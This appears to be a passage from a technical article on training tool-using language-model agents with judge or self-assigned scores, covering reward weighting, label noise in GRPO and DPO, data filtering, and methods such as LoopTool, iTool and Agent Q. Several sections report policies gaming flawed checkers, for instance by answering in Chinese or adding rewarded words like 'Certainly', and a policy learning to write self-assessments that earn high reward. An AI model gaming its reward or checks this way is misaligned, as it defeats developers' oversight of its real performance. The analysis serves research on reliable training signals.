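Developers can also add the judge's score to a result that a program has checked. *ReGRPO* (2026) trains tool-using agents with the reward

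$$R(\tau) = \lambda_{\text{exec}} \cdot \text{Success}(\tau) + \lambda_{\text{val}} \cdot V(\tau) - \eta \cdot C(\tau)$$

where $\text{Success}(\tau)$ records whether trajectory $\tau$ succeeded, $V(\tau)$ is a weighted sum of three scores from a verifier, $C(\tau)$ is a cost, and $\lambda_{\text{exec}}$, $\lambda_{\text{val}}$ and $\eta$ set the weight of each part.

The weights matter more than one might expect. Suppose the Madrid task comes with a recorded date, so that a program gives A a 1 and the other calls 0. The developers divide the self-scores by 10 and add them:

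| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-score only | 0.79 | 1.14 | −0.61 | −1.31 |
| Outcome plus self-score | 1.58 | 0.12 | −0.69 | −1.01 |
| Outcome plus half the self-score | 1.68 | −0.17 | −0.66 | −0.85 |

The entries are GRPO advantages. Adding the outcome at equal weight gives A a much larger advantage than B, but B's advantage is still slightly positive. It becomes negative only when the self-score has less weight.

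At each step, Agent Q averages a value from its search with the model's own ranking. LoopTool uses the judge's verdict to correct the training data, not to compute the reward. A program sets the reward to 1 or 0 by comparing each call with a reference call. When the two differ, an outside judge, Qwen3-32B, decides which is wrong. If it finds only the reference wrong, the policy's call replaces the reference, and if it rejects both, the example is dropped. A mistake by this judge is harder to see than a bad score because it looks like a verified answer in the next round.

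### Does the update pass through the judge?

In principle, training could work backwards from the score, through the judge, to the policy's weights. In practice it doesn't. Rafailov and colleagues point out that language models generate discrete pieces of text, so there is no smooth path along which to compute such a change. In GRPO the advantage acts as a fixed multiplier on the update for the text that the policy wrote:

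$$\hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in which to change the weights to make $y_i$ more probable. Nothing in this expression trains the judge to be more generous, even if the judge has the same weights as the policy. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the derivation of DPO also treats the reward as fixed.

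If a judge shares the policy's current weights, every update to the policy also changes the judge, but only as a side effect. The effect is more direct if the policy writes the verdict as part of its trajectory, because the update may then train on the verdict too. The policy can then learn to write whichever assessments go with high rewards. Developers can prevent this by leaving the verdict out of the update, as they do with tool results.

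### Random mistakes and consistent ones

All these methods can still work with a surprising number of wrong verdicts if the errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability may depend on whether the answer is correct, but on nothing else about the question or answer. The probability of a systematic error does depend on something else in the question or answer, such as a keyword or a date format.

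For pass-or-fail rewards, the effect of random errors has a simple formula. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, explain that these errors multiply GRPO's signal, before the division by the standard deviation, by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

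If a judge accepts 20% of wrong calls and rejects 10% of correct ones, a correct call earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong call 0.2. The difference, $J$, is 0.7, so the agent learns more slowly than it would with a perfect judge, but in the right direction. At $J = 0$ the verdicts contain no information about whether a call is correct, and below 0 they train the agent to make wrong calls.

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though $J$ is 0.4 at that rate and the formula predicts only slower learning. The effect of reward errors evidently depends on the model as well as the error rate.

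DPO reacts differently because it weights each pair by how strongly the policy's preference conflicts with the label. Suppose the policy has correctly learned to include the passenger number, and the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss has reached 2 for correctly labeled pairs. Each of those pairs now has a weight of 0.12, while a pair with a flipped label has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the gradients from the two groups cancel out when the expression reaches about 2.2, so the policy keeps the right preference but training can't strengthen it further.

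Experiments suggest that the damage can be worse than this calculation implies. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a set of safety preferences and found plain DPO highly sensitive to the errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a correction for cases where the developers know the share of flipped labels, $\epsilon$:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \ell(y_w, y_l) + \frac{\epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}\,\big[\ell(y_w, y_l) - \ell(y_l, y_w)\big]$$

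Here $\ell(y_l, y_w)$ is the DPO loss on the same pair with its labels swapped. The denominator equals $J$ for a judge that makes both kinds of error at rate $\epsilon$, so it reaches zero when $\epsilon$ is 50%. The correction assumes that labels flip at random, so it would do little for a judge that always misreads the same dates.

With filtering, a wrongly rejected call removes one good example from the training set, and a wrongly accepted call adds a bad one. If these errors are random, the filter might let in a missing passenger number one time and a wrong city the next, so no single type of mistake is reinforced much. The share of bad examples in the set depends on how often the policy succeeds before filtering.

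Consistent mistakes don't average out. If the judge's preference for B over A were random, A would score higher in about half the groups and the training updates would roughly cancel. But a judge that always reads the month first will favour the wrong date whenever a day-first date like "3/4" appears. Filtering then keeps examples with that mistake, DPO trains the model on it in every pair that meets the minimum score gap, and GRPO keeps rewarding it.

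Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a program that checked sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then used it to train two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

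Consistently accepting wrong answers did far more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect checker, stalled at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". The damage depended on what else the models did when they used the rewarded word. Answers that began with "Certainly" usually went on to reason correctly, but those with "python" contained imitation code and an invented result.

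A checker that accepted near misses is closer to the flight example. After about 50 steps it was approving almost every wrong answer, so most groups had equal rewards and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the right answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because it pushed the model in one direction. Call B is also nearly right, and its error is in a consistent direction. The comparison is only suggestive, since Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how a checker's errors affect the training of agents.

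Using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to rescue most of the stalled runs, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers. An agent can't combine a misread date with the correct one, because a tool call accepts only one departure date.

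## What happens when the model's verdict decides which examples are kept?

A judge that makes many mistakes can still improve the training data, as long as it accepts a larger share of the correct attempts than of the wrong ones. The size of the improvement depends on how much larger that share is.

### How much can a filter improve the data?

Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's attempts is correct, and the judge accepts correct attempts at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. Then $pt$ of all attempts are both correct and accepted, and $(1-p)f$ are wrong and accepted. The share of correct attempts among those kept is

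$$q = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With $p = 0.3$, $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$, the judge accepts 240 of the 300 correct attempts in a batch of 1,000 and 210 of the 700 wrong ones. The correct share rises from 30% of all attempts to 53% of the accepted ones, so nearly half the examples the policy learns to imitate are still wrong.

The filter helps when $q > p$. Dividing both sides by $p$ gives $t > pt + (1-p)f$, which simplifies to $t > f$. This is the same condition as $J > 0$ for rewards, because $J = t - f$. For a filter, however, the ratio of the two rates matters more than the difference, as we can see by writing the formula in terms of odds:

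$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{t}{f}$$

A judge that accepts 40% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones has a smaller $J$ than the first judge (0.35 against 0.5). Yet it raises the correct share of the kept examples to 77%, because it accepts correct attempts at 8 times the rate of wrong ones, compared with 2.7 times for the first judge. It keeps only 155 of 1,000 examples, while the first judge keeps 450.

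A weak policy needs a much more selective judge. If only 5% of attempts are correct, the first judge raises the share of correct attempts among those kept to 12%.

The average rates can also hide a type of error that the judge consistently misses. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attempts involve dates like "3/4", and the judge always approves the wrong reading and rejects the right one. On the other 900 it does well, with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$. If 30% of attempts are correct in both groups, the overall rates are $t = 0.81$ and $f = 0.28$, and 55% of the kept attempts are correct. That share is slightly higher than the first judge's, but misread dates make up 16% of the training set, compared with 7% of the original attempts, and the training set contains no correct readings of these dates.

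### Filtering without an answer key

*ReST meets ReAct*, by Aksitov and colleagues, was an early attempt to train a tool-using agent this way. Its search agent answered questions that needed several searches. The agent decided whether to search again, summarised what it found and drafted an answer. It then checked whether the draft was relevant to the question and whether the search results supported it. Both checks were part of each attempt, so the agent could revise its answer before submitting it.

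In a separate judging step, a prompted language model ranked alternative versions of the agent's steps, and the researchers trained on the preferred ones. After two rounds, a small model performed comparably to the large prompted model they had started with, using about a hundredth of the parameters. Some of that gain came from distillation, in which the small model learned from the much larger model's attempts, so we can't credit all of it to the ranking.

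Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks*, used a simpler filter and measured how well it worked. Their agent, the open model Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat, attempted each of the 812 tasks in WebArena once. These tasks are set on realistic websites and include, for example, finding the driving time between two places. The researchers discarded any attempt in which the agent wrote that the task was "impossible" or that it "cannot" make progress, along with any that had an empty or negative final answer, an error from the website, or output that software couldn't parse.

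Patel and colleagues call the first of these checks a form of self-critique, but it's a limited one. The filter searched for signs that the model had already given up, and no one asked the model to judge a finished attempt. The website's error messages came from outside the model.

Even so, the filter was quite selective. The rates that Patel and colleagues report imply these counts:

| | Kept | Discarded |
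|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 25 | 33 |
| Failed attempts | 33 | 721 |

Before filtering, 7.1% of the examples are correct ($p$). The filter keeps 43% of the correct examples ($t$) and 4.4% of the incorrect ones ($f$). The ratio $t/f$ is nearly 10, and filtering raises the correct share from 7.1% to 43%. The paper also reports an accuracy of 0.919 for the filter, which is misleading because a filter that discarded everything would score 0.929.

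The filter discarded more than half of the successes. Some of those losses probably did no harm, because the filter removes immediate "N/A" answers on purpose. An agent that gives this answer to every task gets 38 WebArena tasks (4.68%) right, but it would be a bad idea to teach an agent to give up at once.

The researchers next fine-tuned the model on individual steps from the 58 kept attempts. Each example contained the task, the current page and the previous action, with the agent's next action as the target. A failed attempt can contain many sensible steps, which may be why the training set could still help even though most of its attempts failed.

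| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.14% |
| Kept attempts | 8.87% |
| Kept attempts plus invented tasks | 9.36% |
| Invented tasks only | 6.16% |
| Kept attempts, two rounds | 8.37% |

For the invented tasks, the model made up new goals, web pages and actions, using the kept attempts as examples. The best result was a relative improvement of 31%, or only 18 more tasks. The agent also trained on its own attempts at the test tasks. It never saw the correct answers, but the experiment still provides little evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4 completed about 14% of WebArena tasks at the time.

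A second round didn't help. The agent completed four fewer tasks than after the first, which is too small a difference to show real harm. But the second round also produced more training examples, and a larger share of them came from failed attempts. Since the policy had improved slightly, the filter had probably become less selective. The model may have learned from examples in which it never called a task impossible. If it then used the word less often when it failed, a filter that searches for "impossible" would catch fewer failures.

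Patel and colleagues could use error messages from a real environment. In *Close the Loop*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead filtered fully simulated conversations, with separate models playing the user, the assistant and the tools. During each conversation, a self-reflection step checked for invented tool requests and invalid arguments and tried to correct them. Afterwards, a group of validator agents voted on whether to keep the conversation.

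Li and colleagues' self-reflection step corrected 88% of the errors it found in single-turn data but only 12% of those in longer conversations, and they had to discard many samples. When they trained a model without this step, its score for recognising that no available tool suited the request fell from 88.9% to 4.86%, meaning it called a tool in almost every such case. The standard instruction-tuned version of the same 32-billion-parameter model scores 80.2%, so bad examples can evidently remove an ability that ordinary training provides.

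However, this result doesn't show whether a model can filter its own training data, because Li and colleagues report generating the data with Qwen3-Coder-30B and training versions of Qwen2.5 on it. The "self" in self-reflection therefore refers, at least initially, to the model that wrote the conversations.

### Correcting the answer key

The judge's verdict can also correct a training example's existing reference call, as in LoopTool (Zhang et al., ACL 2026).

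The main policy being trained was Qwen3-8B. The judge was the larger Qwen3-32B, a related model that was not being trained. Qwen3-32B had also helped create the data it judged, a collection of about 28,000 tool-call examples from simulated conversations. An example entered the collection only if it passed both a rule-based check and a check by Qwen3-32B.

Each round starts with GRPO training, in which the policy makes 12 attempts at each example and receives rewards based on the reference call. The policy then makes one more prediction for every example, always choosing the most probable next token. If the prediction differs from the reference, the judge receives both calls along with the conversation, the date and the definitions of the available tools.

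The judge returns one of four verdicts and a short analysis of the error. Zhang and colleagues chose this format because the judge only has to compare two existing calls, whereas writing a corrected label would require it to solve the task itself.

| Verdict | What happens to the example | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction wrong | It stays, with its original label | 1,152 | 2,257 | 2,734 |
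| Label wrong | The prediction becomes the new label | 767 | 1,129 | 997 |
| Both wrong | It is dropped | 1,486 | 1,001 | 924 |
| Both right | It stays only if the policy was unsure | 14,899 | 13,917 | 13,649 |

Each column adds up to 18,304, the size of the whole training set, so the last row evidently includes predictions that matched the label exactly.

In one published example of a useful correction, a user asked how the euro had moved against the dollar over a year. The reference call used the dollar as the base currency, which measures the dollar against the euro. The policy's call had the currencies in the right order, and the judge replaced the reference call. Both calls are valid, so a schema check would have missed the mistake.

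The other published example is less reassuring because the judge reached the correct verdict but misidentified the error. The user wanted, among other things, a number spelled out in French and a list of Dutch spell-checking rules. The policy made the correct call for the Dutch rules, but for the French number it used the rule-listing tool instead of the spelling tool. The judge marked the prediction wrong, but its analysis attributed the error to the use of French in the Dutch request, which the policy hadn't done.

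Such a mistake could matter because LoopTool reuses the analysis. For each example where the prediction or the label was wrong, Qwen3-32B receives the two calls and the error analysis, then writes four new examples of similar difficulty. Rules and Qwen3-32B check these as well. By the fourth round, the new examples made up 45% of the training set.

### When does replacing labels help?

Replacing labels is riskier than filtering. Both can add a poor example to the training set, but a bad replacement also destroys a good label.

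Suppose the policy's call is right in 300 of 1,000 disagreements and the label is right in the other 700. If the judge replaces the label in 80% of the 300 cases and 30% of the 700, it corrects 240 labels and ruins 210, so the number of wrong labels falls only from 300 to 270. If it replaced 40% of the correct labels instead, it would ruin 280 and leave the data worse than before, even though $t$ (80%) would still be twice $f$ (40%).

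Replacement helps only if $pt > (1-p)f$, meaning that more than half of the replacements are right. The WebArena filter would not meet this condition, since only 43% of the attempts it accepted were correct.

LoopTool's judge has an advantage here because it receives both candidates and can reject both. But its error rate is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues report no human check of the verdicts. Instead, they gave the same examples to GPT-4o, which agreed with Qwen3-32B 97.3% to 98.8% of the time, depending on the round.

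This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most of the examples were easy "both right" cases, many of them apparently exact matches. In the first round, 2.7% disagreement amounts to about 490 examples, compared with 767 replaced labels. If all the disagreements fell among the 3,405 examples in which Qwen3-32B found something wrong, the two judges agreed on only about 85% of those. The judges could also agree and both be wrong, for instance if both read "3/4" as 4 March.

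The first round gives another reason for caution. Qwen3-32B rejected 2,253 labels, or 12% of the training set (counting both "label wrong" and "both wrong" verdicts), although it had previously approved all the conversations they came from. Seeing an alternative call may have helped it notice real errors, which is the best argument for the comparison format, or its verdicts may be inconsistent. Having people check a sample would have shown which explanation was right.

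The order of the calls might matter too. Both published examples put the reference first and the prediction second, and the paper doesn't describe repeating the comparison with the order swapped.

### How much did LoopTool's verdicts contribute?

On the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, Qwen3-8B's overall score rose from 65.19% to 74.93% over four rounds of training. Qwen3-32B, which generated and judged the data, scored 69.25%. On ACEBench, another test of tool use, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 73.4%, the original 67.1%, and Qwen3-32B 72.2%.

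It's tempting to conclude that a judge can train a model to surpass it. But most of the improvement didn't depend on the judge's verdicts during training. Zhang and colleagues also trained the policy for the same number of rounds on the original examples, without replacing labels or adding new data:

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LoopTool | 71.20% | 73.00% | 74.34% | 74.93% |
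| LoopTool without the verdicts | – | 71.30% | 72.61% | – |
| Original examples only | 71.16% | 72.18% | 73.45% | 73.26% |

The original examples alone were enough to overtake Qwen3-32B. By the fourth round, the verdicts and new examples together had added 1.67 percentage points to a gain of about 8 points.

In the middle row, the researchers removed the judging step, treated every mismatch as the policy's mistake, and kept the original label. This lowered the score by about 1.7 points in each of the two rounds they tested, and the loop did worse than training on the original examples alone. LoopTool was generating new examples from its errors, so a wrong label could spread to several of them. The verdicts seem to have prevented this. The drop was largest on multi-turn tasks, where the round-two score fell from 49.00% to 43.88%.

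The judge drops examples in which both calls are wrong, so removing it also kept those examples. The ablation therefore measures the combined effect of all the verdicts and can't isolate the effect of replacing labels. Judging took about 3 GPU-hours in the first round, compared with 172 for GRPO.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, keeping Qwen3-32B as judge and data generator. The score rose from 49.72% to 61.00% in three rounds. Llama and Qwen come from different developers, so the method doesn't seem to require a policy and judge from the same model family.

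The trained model appeared to get worse in one respect. It scored 61.11% at recognising when a tool was suitable, down from the leaderboard's figure of 77.78% for the original Qwen3-8B. This drop may mean little, because all the scores on that part of the test are multiples of 1/18, which suggests a difference of only three cases. The trained model was better at recognising when no tool was suitable (87.67%, up from 79.08%).

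### Choosing examples by comparison with a known call

The policy's attempts can help select training data even without a judge. *ToolACE-R* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) used them to find examples of suitable difficulty. A program compared the attempts with a reference call, and the policy still learned the reference call as the answer.

The program measures the overlap between two calls to the same tool by dividing the number of matching arguments by the number of distinct arguments across both calls. If the tools differ, the overlap is zero. With call A as the reference for the Madrid request, B matches on three of five distinct arguments (3 April and 4 March count separately) and scores 0.6. C scores 3/4, or 0.75, and D scores 0.

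The policy attempts each example eight times, and the example's difficulty is 1 minus the average overlap across those attempts. Zeng and colleagues keep examples with a difficulty above 0 and below 0.9. If the policy always makes call A, the example is too easy, and if it always searches for hotels, the example is too hard. If it always makes call B, the difficulty is 0.4 and the example is kept.

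In this last case, self-judged filtering would keep call B as an example to imitate if the self-judge misread the date. In ToolACE-R, the repeated misreading is instead a reason to train on the request, with call A as the target. This works only if the reference is right, and ToolACE-R has no step for finding bad labels.

The researchers also add self-refinement examples, which teach the policy to revise its own calls. Each contains a request, the policy's first answer, a general instruction such as "Please refine your answer" and the reference call. If the first answer to the Madrid request was B, the policy learns to revise it to A. The training update excludes the first answer, so the policy doesn't learn to produce the mistake. When the first answer was already correct, the example repeats it, which teaches the policy to keep correct answers.

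These methods raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard's single-turn tasks from 76.83% to 86.33%. Removing selection by difficulty reduced the score to 85.04%, and also removing the refinement examples reduced it to 84.42%. As with LoopTool, ordinary training on reference calls accounts for most of the gain.

Selection worked slightly better when the policy being trained made the attempts. Using Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen2.5-7B instead gave slightly lower scores, 85.50% and 85.97%, even though they selected more data. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that the right difficulty depends on the learner. That is a good reason to involve the policy in choosing its training data, which can be done without trusting its opinion of its own work.

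After training, the model can keep refining a call until it gives the same answer twice in a row. This raised the score on API-Bank, another tool-use test, from 75.89% to 81.22%, but the score on the Berkeley tasks rose only from 86.33% to 86.83%. Repeating an answer is a kind of implicit verdict, but it measures stability rather than correctness. An agent that consistently reads "3/4" as 4 March would give call B twice in a row and stop.

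## How do a model's own scores guide a search over actions?

A single attempt at a task doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at a given step. A tree search returns the agent to that step to try other actions, which gives developers several actions taken from the same point, as single-step preference pairs require. But there are far too many branches to try them all, and in many tasks the agent succeeds or fails only at the end. The model's own scores can guide the search before then by indicating which actions look promising.

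### One pass through the tree

Monte Carlo tree search is best known from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. For an agent, each point in the tree is a state, such as a web page together with the actions that led to it, and each branch is an action. Each pass selects a promising path, expands it with new actions, simulates the rest of the task, and uses the result to update the estimated values of the actions along the path.

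Suppose the Madrid agent practises on a simulated booking site, which returns 1 if the final booking matches a recorded date and number of seats, and 0 otherwise. The search has made seven passes. Two began with call A, and one of those succeeded. Four began with B and one with D, and all five failed.

To select an action, the search weighs each action's record against how rarely it has tried that action. Agent Q uses this rule:

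$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1 + N(s')}}\, \right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward of the passes that took action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ and $N(s')$ are the numbers of visits to $s$ and to the state that $a$ leads to, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours actions it has tried less often. With $c = 1$, A scores 1.31, D 0.99 and B 0.62, so the search selects A. D scores higher than B only because the search has tried it less often.

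The search repeats this choice down the tree until it reaches a state it hasn't explored, say the page for one flight. There the policy proposes several next actions, such as booking two seats or returning to the list, and the agent carries one out. The policy then keeps choosing actions until the task ends. If the booking is right, the search passes the reward of 1 back along the path, and A's average rises from 0.5 over two passes to 0.67 over three.

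On the first pass, every action has an average of zero and no visits, so these statistics can't distinguish between actions. A self-score can break the tie. If the judge misreads "3/4" and favours B, the search will try B first, but on a simulated site this wastes only one pass. The error does more lasting harm if the self-score also enters the value used to choose the preferred action in a training pair.

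### Adding a self-score to the outcome

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) combined search, self-evaluation and step-level preference pairs in a way that later work on agents adopted. Its policy, Mistral-7B, answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions without tools, one reasoning step at a time, and the search branched at each step.

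Each state $s$ gets a value $R(s)$, and the reward for a step is the change in that value:

$$R(s) = O(s) + C(s), \qquad r(s_t, a) = R(s_{t+1}) - R(s_t)$$

The outcome $O$ is 1 for a finished solution with the right answer, −1 for one with a wrong answer and 0 for an unfinished solution. The self-score $C$ is the probability that the current policy assigns to the option marking the reasoning as correct, given an evaluation prompt with the question and the steps so far. Ties are rare because $C$ is a probability between 0 and 1 rather than a whole-number grade. A finished right answer is worth at least 1 and a finished wrong one at most 0, so the self-score can't reverse their order.

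The backup step combines these rewards. The value of an action is its own reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

$$Q(s_t, a) \leftarrow r(s_t, a) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

$V$ averages the values of the next actions, with more weight on those the search visited more, and $\gamma$ is the discount. Since every reward is a difference, most of the self-scores cancel out. Over three steps with $\gamma = 1$, the rewards add up to $R(s_3) - R(s_0)$, and the self-scores for the two states in between disappear. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total is

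$$0.1\,R(s_1) + 0.09\,R(s_2) + 0.81\,R(s_3) - R(s_0)$$

so the last state still dominates. The policy's opinion of an unfinished solution matters most when the search hasn't gone beyond it.

The policy also influences which steps the search explores. Xie and colleagues multiply the exploration term in their selection rule by the policy's length-adjusted probability for each step. The search therefore tends to start with steps that the policy already rates as likely, and the same policy then scores what the search finds.

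At each depth of the tree, the steps with the highest and lowest $Q$ form a preference pair. The researchers train on these pairs with a version of DPO that treats each label as possibly wrong. The assumed chance of an error is the rejected step's share of the two steps' visits. For example, if the search visited the preferred step nine times and the rejected one three times, the assumed chance is 25%.

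### Could the model score its steps without the answer?

The evaluation prompt also contained an example answer taken from the ground truth. Xie and colleagues tested how well the self-scores separated good solutions from bad ones with and without this example. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% for guessing).

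| Test | With the example answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.7% | 62.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 76.6% | 48.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 65.2% | 55.8% |

Without access to the answer, Mistral-7B's self-scores on competition problems were no better than guesses. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, and a stronger one would presumably do better unaided. Still, the result undermines the most natural reading of "self-evaluation", that a model can tell good steps from bad ones using only what it knew when it wrote them. The comparison measures only the scores, not the policies that different scores would have produced.

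The training raised accuracy from 75.9% to 80.7% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 32.2% on MATH. Training on pairs of whole answers, with the same kinds of score and a similar amount of computation, reached 79.7% and 32.9%, so searching over single steps made little difference in mathematics. Adding worked solutions to the search helped more. It raised the accuracy of the training signal from 81.2% to 97.9%, and the policy reached 81.8% on GSM8K and 34.7% on MATH.

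Step-level pairs had a clearer advantage on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The policy reached 74.8% with step-level pairs and 63.1% with whole-answer pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers did better than either, at 79.3%. The researchers suggest that the base model lacked some of the knowledge these questions needed, so longer reasoning gave it more chances to make mistakes.

Xie and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to search again with each new policy. If all the pairs come from one fixed policy, they may never include a mistake that the trained policy has come to favour, so training can't correct it. In a simplified setting with a finite number of possible answers, they prove that sampling from the latest policy avoids this problem and eventually puts all the probability on the best answer. The proof assumes that the best answer wins every comparison it appears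 in. A self-judge that always prefers a worse call to the best one violates that assumption, and further sampling would only produce more pairs with the same wrong label.

### iTool grades tool calls against a reference

Zeng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied this scheme to tool calls in *Boosting Tool Use of Large Language Models via Iterative Reinforced Fine-Tuning*. (This is not the Zeng of ToolACE-R.) Their system, iTool, first fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on synthetic tool-use conversations, ordered from easy to hard. Difficulty depends on how many tools the model can choose from, how long their definitions are and how many calls the answer needs.

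For the search, the researchers pick examples where the policy finds the reference answer surprising. They measure this by perplexity, which for a reference answer $y$ of $n$ tokens is

$$h = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{-1/n}$$

where $x$ includes the request and the available tools. If the policy gives each token a probability of one half, $h$ is 2. A policy that confidently reads "3/4" as 4 March gives a low probability to the date in call A, which raises the perplexity. Confident errors can therefore attract attention, as they did in ToolACE-R's selection by difficulty.

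Each step in the search is a tool call or a piece of text. The tree is small, with at most three levels, three branches from each state and five passes. Zeng and colleagues adopt the formula $R = O + C$ and describe $C$ as the policy's confidence that the step is correct, though their appendix gives it a more specific meaning.

The evaluation prompt gives the policy the reference response and its own response, and asks it to compare the two. It lists five criteria: the function names, the number of parameters, their names, their values and types, and similarity of meaning. It also tells the policy to treat a fragment of the reference as excellent, since a partial branch would otherwise lose marks for being unfinished. The policy chooses one of four grades:

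| Grade | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Meets every criterion and almost matches the reference | 1.0 |
| Acceptable | Minor discrepancies | 0.1 |
| Fair | Significant issues | −1.0 |
| Poor | Fails most or all criteria | −2.0 |

The self-score is a weighted sum of the policy's probabilities for the four grades, averaged over four samples. If the policy assigns call B a 75% probability of Acceptable and 25% of Fair, the self-score is $0.75 \times 0.1 - 0.25 \times 1.0$, or −0.175. Call A would score close to 1.

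With these weights, the self-score can outweigh the outcome, which the original scheme prevented. If iTool gives right and wrong outcomes the same values as Xie and colleagues did, a correct response graded Poor scores −1, below a wrong response graded Excellent, which scores 0. Such misgrading should be rare because the prompt includes the reference.

The judge can mark down call B just by detecting that 4 March isn't 3 April. A program could check most of the criteria, as Lin and colleagues' formula does, but a model can also match "3 April" with "2026-04-03" or judge a reply that contains no tool call.

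One of iTool's published pairs shows why that last ability is useful. A user asked for an analysis of customer reviews without supplying any. In the rejected response, the policy made up a review and called the analysis tool with it, while in the preferred one it asked the user for the reviews. A basic schema check might well pass the call with the made-up review, because it has roughly the right form.

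Zeng and colleagues then discard three kinds of pair: those whose two steps are more than 95% similar, those whose values differ by less than 0.1, and those whose preferred step has a value below 0.3. The last rule prevents a bad call from being preferred merely because the alternative was worse. The similarity rule may be less helpful. If calls A and B differ only in their dates, 2026-04-03 and 2026-03-04, they might differ in two characters out of about 85. They would be 98% similar by a character-by-character measure, and the filter would remove the one pair that trains the policy on the date.

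### Did iTool's self-scores help?

The results below are for the Llama policy on the third version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. "Live" tasks come from real users, and "non-live" tasks come from the benchmark's developers.

| Training | Overall | Non-live | Live | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.15% | 81.15% | 57.93% | 11.38% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.44% | 88.94% | 74.99% | 17.38% |
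| Easy-to-hard fine-tuning | – | 88.35% | 75.84% | 19.65% |
| Full iTool | 63.26% | 88.82% | 78.29% | 23.84% |

Most of the improvement over the original model came from ordinary fine-tuning. The search and preference stage then added 2.5 points on live tasks and 4.2 on multi-turn tasks. The final model slightly outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 overall (62.19%), though not on multi-turn tasks, where GPT-4o scored 25.00%. It was also worse than the ordinarily fine-tuned model at recognising that no available tool suited a request (80.72% compared with 85.71%).

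The full method also beat ordinary fine-tuning with two other starting models, by 4.7 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the gain probably isn't specific to one model. The method seems useful, but the ablations don't show how much the self-scores contributed.

To test the search, Zeng and colleagues replaced it with four responses sampled from the policy. They marked the most probable response as preferred and the least probable as rejected, and performance fell. But this change also removed the outcome check and the reference-based grading. If the policy already gave call B the highest probability, training would have raised that probability further. The experiment shows that search with an answer key works better than relying on the policy's own probabilities, which is unsurprising. A run that kept the search and the outcome check but dropped $C$ would have tested the self-score.

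### Agent Q ranks actions without an answer

Agent Q, by Putta and colleagues, offers a better test because its critic is not given a reference answer. At each web page, the policy proposes $K$ actions, and the critic, a frozen copy of the base model, picks the one that seems most useful for completing the user's task. The critic then picks again from the remaining actions until all $K$ are ranked. Ranking the four Madrid calls this way takes three queries instead of one query for the whole order, but each query is simpler.

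The ranking guides which actions the search explores first. It also enters the value used to build preference pairs:

$$Q(s, a) = \alpha\, \tilde{Q}(s, a) + (1 - \alpha)\, \hat{Q}(s, a)$$

Here $\tilde{Q}$ is the average outcome from the search, $\hat{Q}$ is a value based on the critic's ranking, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. Two actions form a pair if their values differ by at least a fixed threshold.

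After eight passes on the simulated booking site, A's average is 0.67, and B and D have never succeeded. Suppose the critic misreads the date and ranks B first, A second and D third, and that these ranks count as 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Call | Search value | Ranking value | Average with α = 0.5 | Average with α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| B (wrong date) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
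| D (wrong tool) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

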